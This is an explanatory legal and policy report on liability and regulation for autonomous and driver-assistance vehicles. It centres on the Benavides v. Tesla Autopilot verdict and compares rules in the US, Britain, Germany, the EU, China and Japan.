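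Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. Under strict product liability, the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The defect can be an inadequate warning, a manufacturing fault in one item, or a design fault in the whole product line. A cracked camera mount is a manufacturing defect. A software error is nearly always a design defect, because every car runs the same software.

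That classification matters because a design defect is much harder to prove than a manufacturing defect. Lawyers for the victims of a 2019 Tesla crash tried to avoid this problem by arguing that mistakes in developing AI might count as manufacturing defects. Beth Bloom, the federal judge in southern Florida who heard the case, rejected the argument in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) because nothing suggested that the car's software differed from what Tesla intended.

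### What counts as a defective design?

American courts use two tests for a defective design, and Florida accepts both. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a foreseeable way.

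Suppose a maker could have added radar to 3.2 million cars for $200 each, or $640 million in all. If the radar would have prevented 100 deaths, and the jury values each life at $10 million, the benefit is $1 billion and leaving it out was unreasonable. If it would have prevented only 50, the benefit is $500 million and the maker wins. The result depends on how many deaths the radar would have prevented, which can probably be estimated only from the maker's own data.

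A design defect is harder to prove in a neural network because there is no faulty line of code. The network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of parameters, and the injured person has to propose a better design for them. Training on more pictures of traffic cones might have prevented the crash, but it would have changed parameters the car also uses for everything else. If the old software causes 100 injuries a year, and a retrained version would have spared the plaintiff but caused 105, the retrained version isn't a safer design. Comparing the two would take the company's model, its simulator and experts, which few ordinary injury claims could pay for.

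Lawyers can get around the problem by challenging design choices, such as which sensors to fit, where the software will switch on and how it checks that the driver is watching. They can also rely on a rule in the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product law, which lets a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that normally results from one. That rule would probably cover a driverless car that hits a wall on a clear day, but it might not cover one that misjudges a half-flooded street.

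The consumer-expectations test doesn't require an alternative design, but few people know what to expect of a self-driving car in fog. Pedestrians, who didn't buy the car, expect only that it won't hit them. Advertising can also shape consumers' expectations. According to the evidence before Bloom, Tesla's own surveys showed that a significant number of consumers wrongly thought the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself.

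Software updates create another problem. Under Florida law, the defect must have existed when the product left the maker's hands, and the jury must judge the design by what engineers knew at the time of manufacture. These rules suit products that don't change after they are sold, such as ladders. But a car built in 2019 may run software written in 2026, and the version that caused a crash may no longer be running on any car by the time of the trial. Federal courts also generally don't let plaintiffs use a later fix as proof of a defect, because that could discourage companies from making repairs. Plaintiffs can use the fix to show that a safer design was possible if the company denies it.

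### Should black ice excuse a computer?

Suppose a car hits black ice at 50 km/h and slides into a cyclist. A human driver might plead sudden emergency. Under this doctrine, a person who faces an unexpected danger they didn't create, with almost no time to think, only has to act as a reasonable person would in that emergency. Some states no longer treat it as a separate rule, because juries already consider the circumstances when they judge whether someone was careful.

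The defence often fails even for human drivers. In 2001 New York's highest court refused it to a driver who had slid down an icy hill, because hours of wintry weather had made the ice foreseeable.

The doctrine allows for human panic, which doesn't apply to software, because engineers chose the car's response long before it reached the ice and had time to think it through. But the doctrine also allows for the limits of what any driver could have done, and those limits apply equally to a computer. A car on ice needs about 98 metres to stop from 50 km/h, whether or not a person is driving.

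A court should therefore excuse a driverless car's failure to stop once it was on the ice, but examine closely why it was travelling at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h it would have needed only 35 metres to stop. A company that operates in Denver should expect ice, and its cars have a thermometer and a weather forecast. Other cars in the fleet may also have slipped on the same road that morning.

This has a limit, because clear ice looks like wet tarmac to a camera, and a car that crawled along every wet road near freezing would risk being hit by other drivers. Ice from a burst pipe on an otherwise dry street would be a real emergency for any driver. The fairest rule is probably to expect the company to foresee more hazards than a person would, but not to expect its car to grip the road any better.

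### The crash on Card Sound Road

The case in which Bloom ruled, *Benavides v. Tesla*, is the most important American test so far of who pays when driver assistance is on. After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, limited the speed to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran the stop sign at the T-junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured.

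The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before the impact. At 62 mph the car covered about 46 metres in that time. It would have needed about 49 metres to stop on a dry road, even with full braking from the moment of the alert.

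McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at that speed. He also knew it was his job to stop at signs, but he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. In three months of owning the car, he had ignored its reminders to pay attention so often that Autopilot locked him out 23 times. He frequently got it back by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. Autopilot had already locked him out once on the trip that ended in the crash.

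### What the jury had to decide

The victims' lawyers said the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on the road where he crashed.

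Tesla asked Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. She refused, because an injury can have several causes, and the victims had evidence that Autopilot had encouraged him to stop paying attention. She dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but left the jury to consider defective design and inadequate warnings. The car's screen displayed instructions to keep hands on the wheel, but no warning that ignoring them could kill someone. The manual included that warning, but McGee hadn't read it, and a jury could conclude that Tesla had made the manual too hard to find on the touchscreen.

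In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, including $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that the victims had sued McGee separately and settled with him. His 67% would have come to about $86 million, which very few private drivers could pay.

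The $243 million verdict against Tesla was the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had won an earlier trial over a death, but the driver in that case had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In the federal case, Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on the software.

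### Was the verdict right?

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator. It also said the victims' experts had never identified a 2019 car with all three missing features. That argument is strong on braking for obstacles outside the lane, which would also have caused more needless stops. It is weaker on the other two features, because General Motors' Super Cruise, sold since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention.

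It is harder to say whether those features would have saved Benavides Leon. Drivers without Autopilot run that stop sign too, and the experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone anyway. The victims argued that he would have been watching the road if the car hadn't been steering for him. His 23 lockouts support this, because they show that he kept relying on the system and that Tesla had a record of it. Nobody can calculate the right percentage, but assigning two thirds of the blame to the driver and one third to Tesla is a reasonable reading of that evidence.

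The punitive damages are more doubtful. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence for them, and in a case about a car's design the maker must have shown a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom let the jury consider them partly because Tesla had not limited the software to the conditions it was designed for, although it had the means and the NTSB had recommended doing so after an earlier crash. But in February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom thought the evidence against Tesla was much fuller in her case.

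Tesla's handling of the crash data also hurt the company. In October 2025, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers didn't exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla had called its failure to produce the evidence earlier a mistake. Before the trial, it also turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

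### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or reduce them to three times the compensation Tesla owes.

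Business groups filed their own brief the same day. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensation, and Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million, which left the $200 million well below it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that she should have used only Tesla's $42.57 million. It cites a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that measured a tobacco company's punitive damages against its own 50% share of the compensation. It also argues that, when compensation is this large, the US Constitution may allow punitive damages only equal to it. The possible results, apart from a new trial or a cut in the compensation itself, are:

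| Decision on appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Florida's cap, based on Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to compensation | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The argument about the cap looks strong because it relies on a recent decision by the state's highest court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

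### Most cases settle

Tesla has since settled other cases before trial. One concerned a Model S on Autopilot that hit a fire truck parked across a California freeway in February 2023, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and badly injuring his brother. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, the judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that the family could use Elon Musk's public claims about the system. The settlement terms are confidential.

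Companies developing driverless cars have often settled lawsuits against them. In January 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors after a collision with one of Cruise's self-driving test cars in San Francisco. He alleged negligent driving by the car rather than a design defect. GM accepted that the car had to use reasonable care but denied that it had failed to do so, and the two sides settled within months. Uber also settled after Elaine Herzberg's death, and Cruise settled with the woman its car dragged in 2023, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

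In June 2025 a cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued Waymo after a passenger getting out of one of its cars opened a door into her path. A taxi driver could have checked the mirror and told the passenger to wait, so the suit raises the question of whether Waymo must do the same. Waymo's terms of service require private arbitration for most disputes with its riders, but cyclists and pedestrians can still go to court.

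Settlements pay victims sooner than a trial and an appeal would. They also keep the company's internal data out of court and give judges few chances to decide how the design tests apply to a car with no driver.

### Three proposals for reform

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed a performance standard in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Under this standard, courts would treat a self-driving car's design as reasonably safe if testing showed that the car was at least twice as safe as human-driven cars and the maker told buyers about the remaining risk. The maker would still pay when a car malfunctioned, but not just because a car working as tested had crashed. Courts would not have to examine a car's neural networks after each crash, and makers would know in advance how safe their cars had to be.

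An average can hide a serious weakness, though. Waymo's injury-crash rate on city streets is between a fifth and a sixth of the human rate, so its cars would easily meet the standard there. If one of them hit a road worker in a closed lane, the company could argue that the design had already met the standard, even though it knew about the fault. A warning to buyers would not protect the worker either. Testers would have to set separate standards for road works, schools and storms, and repeat the tests after major updates.

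In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed replacing most of these lawsuits with a fund, paid for by manufacturers, that would compensate anyone injured in a crash arising from the operation of a highly automated car. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect or carelessness, but they would lose the right to sue the manufacturer over the injury. Workers' compensation covers injuries at work in much the same way.

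The fund is the best of the three options for victims with modest injuries, who can't afford a lawsuit about software. But it would also pay for some crashes that other people caused, which would make safer cars more expensive. It would leave the public with fewer trials like *Benavides*, where a jury saw internal evidence about the product. Abraham and Rabin also wanted to wait until self-driving cars made up about a quarter of registered vehicles. Waymo's 4,488 cars are less than 0.002% of the American total, so the plan wouldn't help people hurt in the next several years.

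William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman propose a smaller change, in which the law would treat the software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would pay whenever the software breached that duty. If a person who drove past a stopped school bus and hit a child would be negligent, so would the computer, and nobody would have to explain what went wrong inside the software. The manufacturer would stay responsible for at least ten seconds after a car asked a human to take over.

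Widen and Koopman's rule, which holds a computer driver to the standard of a careful human, is the easiest to apply now. That standard is sometimes too low, because a computer may react faster than any human and still make mistakes that no human would. A car with radar that detects a pedestrian through fog should have to brake for her, even if a careful human wouldn't have seen her. Victims could still bring a product claim in such cases. The rule could also make a company pay for many crashes even if its cars have far fewer than human drivers do. That is fair, since human drivers with good records also pay when they are careless, and a company with fewer crashes will have fewer to pay for.

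### Britain, Germany and the European Union

Britain separates paying the victim from deciding who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. The insurer can limit what it owes a policyholder who failed to install a safety-critical update. It also owes nothing to a person who caused the accident entirely by carelessly switching the system on at an unsuitable time, which could matter in fog or on ice. The act covers only cars the government recognises as able to drive themselves, so courts have had little chance to interpret it.

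Germany applies its existing rule for ordinary cars to self-driving ones. The keeper, the person or company that runs the car, must carry insurance and pay for injuries the car causes in operation, even when the keeper is not at fault. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. Ordinary black ice does not qualify. The law caps total compensation for deaths and injuries in a crash at €5 million, or €10 million if automated driving was in use. Victims who want more must prove fault or a defect.

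The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, is aimed at makers and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A maker is liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a needed security update. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. They can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it doesn't, they must presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a victim may need to show only that one was likely.

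These rules address several of the problems that American plaintiffs face. But a maker can usually avoid liability if scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control, which may cover some long-tail cases. Cars sold before the date generally stay under the 1985 rules.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025 to replace a 1989 act. If a country is late, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although judges should interpret the older national law in line with it as far as they can.

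The differences show up in two crashes. In one, a driverless car slides on black ice that no careful driver would have expected. In the other, it enters a closed lane and hits a worker. These are the likely results:

| Rule | Black ice | Closed lane |
|---|---|---|
| Geistfeld's standard, if the car passes | Victim's own insurance | Possibly the victim's own insurance |
| Abraham and Rabin's fund | The fund | The fund |
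| Widen and Koopman's computer driver | Victim's own insurance | Manufacturer |
| Britain | Car's insurer | Car's insurer |
| Germany | Keeper and its insurer | Keeper and its insurer |
| EU directive | Maker, only if the victim shows a defect | Maker, with help in proving the defect |

### Does liability slow deployment?

Tesla and its supporters say that verdicts like *Benavides* will make companies abandon safety features. The Chamber argues in its brief that Tesla might have limited its liability by leaving driver assistance out of the 2019 Model S, so the verdict punished it for adding something useful. This argument would be strong if Autopilot only added safety, but the jury heard evidence that it also made drivers less attentive, and makers should have to pay for that effect.

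Mercedes-Benz said it would take responsibility for its Drive Pilot system while the system was driving. Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away, but Mercedes restricted it to certain motorways, limited speeds and good conditions. Tesla sells driver assistance for nearly every road and leaves responsibility with the driver. Accepting liability therefore seems to make a maker more careful about where it lets its system operate, which is part of the purpose of liability. Liability isn't the only factor, since Mercedes reportedly left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in 2026 because of weak demand and high cost.

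Robotaxi companies can't pass responsibility to a driver, yet Waymo has grown quickly. Its cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Paying $50,000 for each crash, including those that other drivers caused, would cost about 3 cents a mile. An award the size of *Benavides* would equal about 62 cents for every driverless mile Waymo has driven. Ordinary claims are therefore unlikely to stop a company with a good safety record, but a rare, very large award could ruin a small company.

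A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026. Tesla has continued to expand. It faces claims of up to $14.5 billion over Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to Electrek, though claimants usually receive much less than they ask for.

Insurers don't seem to be holding the technology back either. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much for miles driven with Full Self-Driving on. That suggests it expects to pay less in claims for those miles, but customers are still insuring their own liability.

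The best evidence on whether liability discourages innovation comes from medicine. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that patenting of medical devices fell by about 14% in American states that limited malpractice damages, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. But in a 2022 study they found that patents for medical implants dropped sharply in the 1990s, after lawsuits over failed implants spread to the companies that supplied the materials. Those suppliers earned little from implants and stopped selling to implant makers. A chipmaker or lidar company that earns little from cars might likewise stop selling to carmakers, even if the carmakers were willing to accept the risk.

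## Who may put a driverless car on the road, and who is punished when it breaks the law?

Ordinary traffic law applies to the driver, who needs a licence and can lose it for driving badly. A driverless car has no driver to license or punish, so lawmakers have had to choose a person or company to take the driver's place.

### The United States

Carmakers in the United States don't need approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall afterwards. The standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none sets how well software must drive. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so federal rules have barely restricted them.

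A car without those controls usually needs an exemption, because some of the standards assume a human driver. A maker can get exemptions for up to 2,500 cars a year, which is fewer than Waymo operates. Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel, received an exemption in August 2025 for demonstration rides and needed further permission to charge fares. The government has since proposed ending the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

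States decide who may drive. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge fares. Since April 2026, companies have had to drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage and prepare a safety case, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

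Driving 50,000 miles proves little by itself. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, a car would have an 83% chance of covering that distance without one. A car five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance. The safety case therefore matters much more than the mileage.

The April rules also gave the DMV milder penalties than suspending or revoking a permit, previously its only options. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV instead worked with the company on a voluntary 50% cut in its fleet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Now the DMV can limit a company's fleet, restrict the hours, roads or weather in which its cars drive, or require a person in the car. November's freeway order against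 Waymo is one such restriction.

In 2017 Texas began letting driverless cars operate without a special permit and barred cities from regulating them. It did not require state authorisation until 2026. For traffic offences, Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the car's operator.

Congress has tried to write national rules since 2017, when the House passed a bill that would have raised the exemption limit to 100,000 cars and stopped states from regulating how the vehicles perform. The Senate never voted on it. A 2026 House bill proposed a limit of 90,000, and in July Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill on how driverless cars should behave around emergency crews (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, 2026). Neither of these two bills appears to have become law by early December. The Trump administration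 is developing its own requirements for how the cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles used in that decision must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For each authorised car, one company, usually the maker or software developer, is responsible for how it drives.

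The act calls a person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge". They can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but they remain responsible for insurance and for taking over when the car properly asks them to. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the trip.

The government has so far brought only part of this system into force and aims to bring in the rest in the second half of 2027. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in driverless trials. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026) explains that the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency issues the permits, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority.

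London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber and the British self-driving company Wayve, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under ordinary private hire rules rather than these permits. A licensed driver sits at the wheel and is legally responsible for the whole journey. No company had by then completed even the first stage of London's driverless permit process, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026).

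### Germany and the European Union

Germany's 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves the area where it will operate. The keeper must maintain the car and provide a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres the car proposes when it can't continue. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly and isn't legally its driver. The maker also has duties, including assessing the car's risks.

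When one European Union country approves a type of car, that approval is normally valid in all the others. Tesla is trying to use this system for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is driver assistance, so the person at the wheel would remain responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority approved it in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171. Some of its functions went beyond existing rules, so approval across the EU depends on a vote by member states, which needs the support of 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

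*Tesla Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that 12 countries supported EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software after Italy endorsed it in November. Germany's transport minister had backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Germany had also called the system's name misleading, and Tesla renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The countries' technical committee did not vote in October but may do so on 15 December (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*).

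ETSC, a European road safety group, had earlier objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities based on one country's decision. The objection is stronger because the Dutch authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to Popa (2026) in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the authority examined the failures in glare and fog that NHTSA is investigating.

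### China and Japan

Some Chinese cities have regulated self-driving cars ahead of national traffic law, which was written for human drivers. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations make the driver responsible for a self-driving car's offences. If the car has no driver, police pursue its owner or manager, who does not receive the licence points a driver would. Beijing and Wuhan have since adopted their own regulations.

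Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. The transport ministry approves the vehicle, and the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the regional police, approves the service. The operator must appoint a supervisor and can lose its permission if it breaks the conditions.

| Place | Who gives permission | Who answers for a driverless car's driving |
|---|---|---|
| California | DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for fares | The company holding the permit |
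| Texas | State authorities, since 2026 | The owner of the driving system |
| Britain, once the act is fully in force | National government | The authorised company, with a licensed operator overseeing trips |
| Germany | Federal authority for the car, state authority for the area | The keeper, technical supervisor and maker, each for their own duties |
| Shenzhen | City authorities | The owner or manager |
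| Japan | Transport ministry and prefectural commission | The service operator |

### Why a ticket needs a driver

Parking tickets are issued to the vehicle, so driverless cars already get them. Waymo's cars collected 589 in San Francisco in 2024, according to The Washington Post. A ticket for a moving violation such as speeding usually goes to the driver, who must pay or go to court and can lose their licence for repeated offences.

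In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an alleged illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket and had to contact the company instead, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025).

California has since let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), in effect since 1 July, the officer leaves the notice where the car's registration papers are kept or gives it to a company representative. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's driving put people at risk. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that fails to do so.

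The violation has no set penalty. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the DMV depends on the company to report its own offence. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that it is unclear how an officer would check that the notice had arrived. Automatically sending the DMV a duplicate would fix this cheaply.

Phil Ting, who wrote the law behind the notices, originally wanted real tickets. He told Mission Local that tickets would become a cost of doing business for billion-dollar companies and were legally unworkable. The legal problem can be solved, as in Texas, where the law names a substitute for the driver. But Ting was right that fines would be a minor expense for such companies. Texas fines a driver between $500 and $1,250 for a first offence of passing a stopped school bus. At the maximum, Waymo would have owed $25,000 for all 20 violations reported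 in Austin, less than the price of one of its cars.

A notice can be more useful than a fine if the regulator uses it to spot patterns. Twenty notices about school buses in a few months would point to a software fault, which the DMV could contain by restricting the cars. The scheme's value depends on the DMV acting on the notices, and the rules don't say how many should trigger a response.

### One offence in three countries

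The school-bus rule itself varies. Unlike American drivers, who must stop, German drivers may pass a stopped bus that has its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace. Britain has no such rule, and the nearest equivalent is the duty to stop for a school crossing patrol, an adult with a sign who helps children cross. The consequences of breaking each rule would be:

| Place | With a human driver | With nobody at the wheel |
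|---|---|---|
| California | Fine of up to $1,000 and possible loss of licence for a year | Notice to the company, no set penalty |
| Britain | Fine of up to £1,000 and three licence points | Penalties for the company from the regulator, once the act is fully in force |
| Germany | Fine, sometimes with a licence point | A fine only if the supervisor, keeper or maker broke one of their own duties |

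In Germany, fines require personal fault. A technical supervisor who approved a bad manoeuvre could be fined for it. But if the software passed the bus too fast without human clearance, each of the three might have done everything the law required, and the authority could then only suspend or withdraw the car's approval.

Britain's planned system gives the regulator more choice. The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the fault, or suspend its authorisation, without having to prove that any individual was careless. Until that system takes effect, the driver in one of Wayve's London cars would get the fine and the penalty points, even if the software made the mistake.

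### When is it a crime?

Most traffic offences don't require proof that the driver meant to break the law, but for a serious crime such as manslaughter, prosecutors must show that a person or company had a guilty state of mind. The person in the driver's seat is the easiest to charge, as in the Uber case. If that seat is empty, California law defines the operator as whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Read literally, that could be a passenger who taps a button to start the ride, though lawmakers almost certainly didn't intend this.

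American prosecutors can charge a company, but proving that it was criminally careless in designing a neural network would be very hard. The case against Cruise was simpler because it concerned a false report to the government. Britain's 2024 act likewise makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. A manager the company has named as responsible can also be guilty. These offences are easier to prove than bad engineering, and they protect the evidence that regulators depend on. But they don't cover a company that honestly reports a known danger and keeps its cars on the road.

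German criminal law applies only to individuals, so a company can't be convicted of negligent homicide, though it can receive an administrative fine of up to €10 million for a manager's offence. After a death involving a driverless car, prosecutors would have to find an engineer, manager or supervisor whose own carelessness caused it. They may find nobody if many people each contributed a little.

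### Has the law held driverless cars back?

Companies often say that slow or inconsistent regulation delays them. If that were the main obstacle, service should have started soon after each government allowed it:

| Place | Law allowed driverless service | First driverless rides open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2017 | December 2022 |
| Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020 |
| California | April 2018 | February 2022 |
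| Germany | July 2021 | None by October 2026 |
| Japan | April 2023 | May 2023 |
| Britain | May 2026, for trials | None by October 2026 |

Texas had the lightest rules of the three American states but was the last to get a service. The comparison is imperfect because companies also chose cities for their weather and for being close to their engineers. Still, it is hard to argue that permits were the main cause of delay when Texas, which didn't require them, waited more than five years.

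California cleared Waymo to carry paying passengers on freeways in March 2024, but the company waited until November 2025 to offer those rides to the public. By then, its cars had been driving on the state's freeways for years, according to Paoletto.

Germany had a driverless-car law for more than five years without a driverless passenger service. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that no such service had launched anywhere in Europe. The first use approved under Germany's law was driverless parking at a Stuttgart airport garage in 2022. Area-by-area approval is slow, which may have discouraged companies, but German carmakers also had no robotaxi ready to launch in 2021. How quickly a country can start also depends heavily on the type of service. Japan started quickly, but its first service used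 small carts that travelled at up to 12 km/h along a route of about 2 kilometres in the town of Eiheiji.

The law has delayed some services. New York has required a person at the wheel, and its governor dropped a plan in February 2026 to allow driverless taxis outside New York City. British law offered no practical route to a driverless taxi service before May 2026, but Wayve still needed a driver in September, which suggests that permission was not the only obstacle. The exemption limit affects Zoox more than Waymo. Tesla already sells in America the system it is waiting to sell across the EU, so the delay there is plainly regulatory. Whether that delay is harmful depends on how the system performs in glare and fog.

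Where driverless taxis now operate, technical readiness and cost seem to have mattered more than permission. That could change as fleets grow. California's freeway order shows how quickly a regulator can become the main limit on deployment after a company's fix has failed.

### One rule or many?

Companies want a single set of rules for a whole country. Los Angeles County has 88 cities, and a robotaxi could cross several in one trip. If each city set its own hours, fleet limits and equipment rules, a company would have to follow the strictest rules or stop at city boundaries. Cities also lack the staff to judge whether driving software is safe. The British government gives similar reasons for national permits, and Connick's letter says there are no plans to hand the decision to TfL.

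Cities say they deal with the consequences when driverless cars get stuck. During the San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, according to KQED. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who supports the technology, then wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough".

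Local officials have little power to act on such complaints. On 14 September, two weeks after Waymo arrived, San Diego's council unanimously passed a resolution asking the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026)). The council couldn't stop the service, which opened to everyone a month later. Transport officials in San Diego repeated the request in November, after the freeway order and an incident at a trolley station (Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026)). An earlier California bill would have let cities cap fleets, restrict hours and penalise moving violations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

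Some opposition to driverless cars is about jobs rather than safety. The president of San Diego's taxi workers' union told ABC 10 News that Waymo's cars are "not fair competition". Protecting taxi jobs may be a reasonable aim, but a city with full control could limit a fleet for that reason and say it was for safety.

California's SB 1246, which became law in the autumn, gives local authorities a narrower power. From 2028 they can fine a company up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The version lawmakers were considering in June would also have imposed a $1,000 fine for any drivable car that blocked the road for more than five minutes. If every stop in the December power cut had lasted that long, those fines would have come to about $1.6 million.

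The June version also required one remote worker for every five cars. Waymo had about 70 on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, according to the committee's *SB 1246* (2026). The committee cited research that one person can best supervise five to seven vehicles, but that study looked at people monitoring cars continuously, whereas Waymo's staff answer requests for help. An industry association preferred to wait and see how an existing rule worked, which since July 2026 has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. That rule seems better than a fixed ratio because it targets the delay that harms people and lets companies work out how many staff they need for a power cut.

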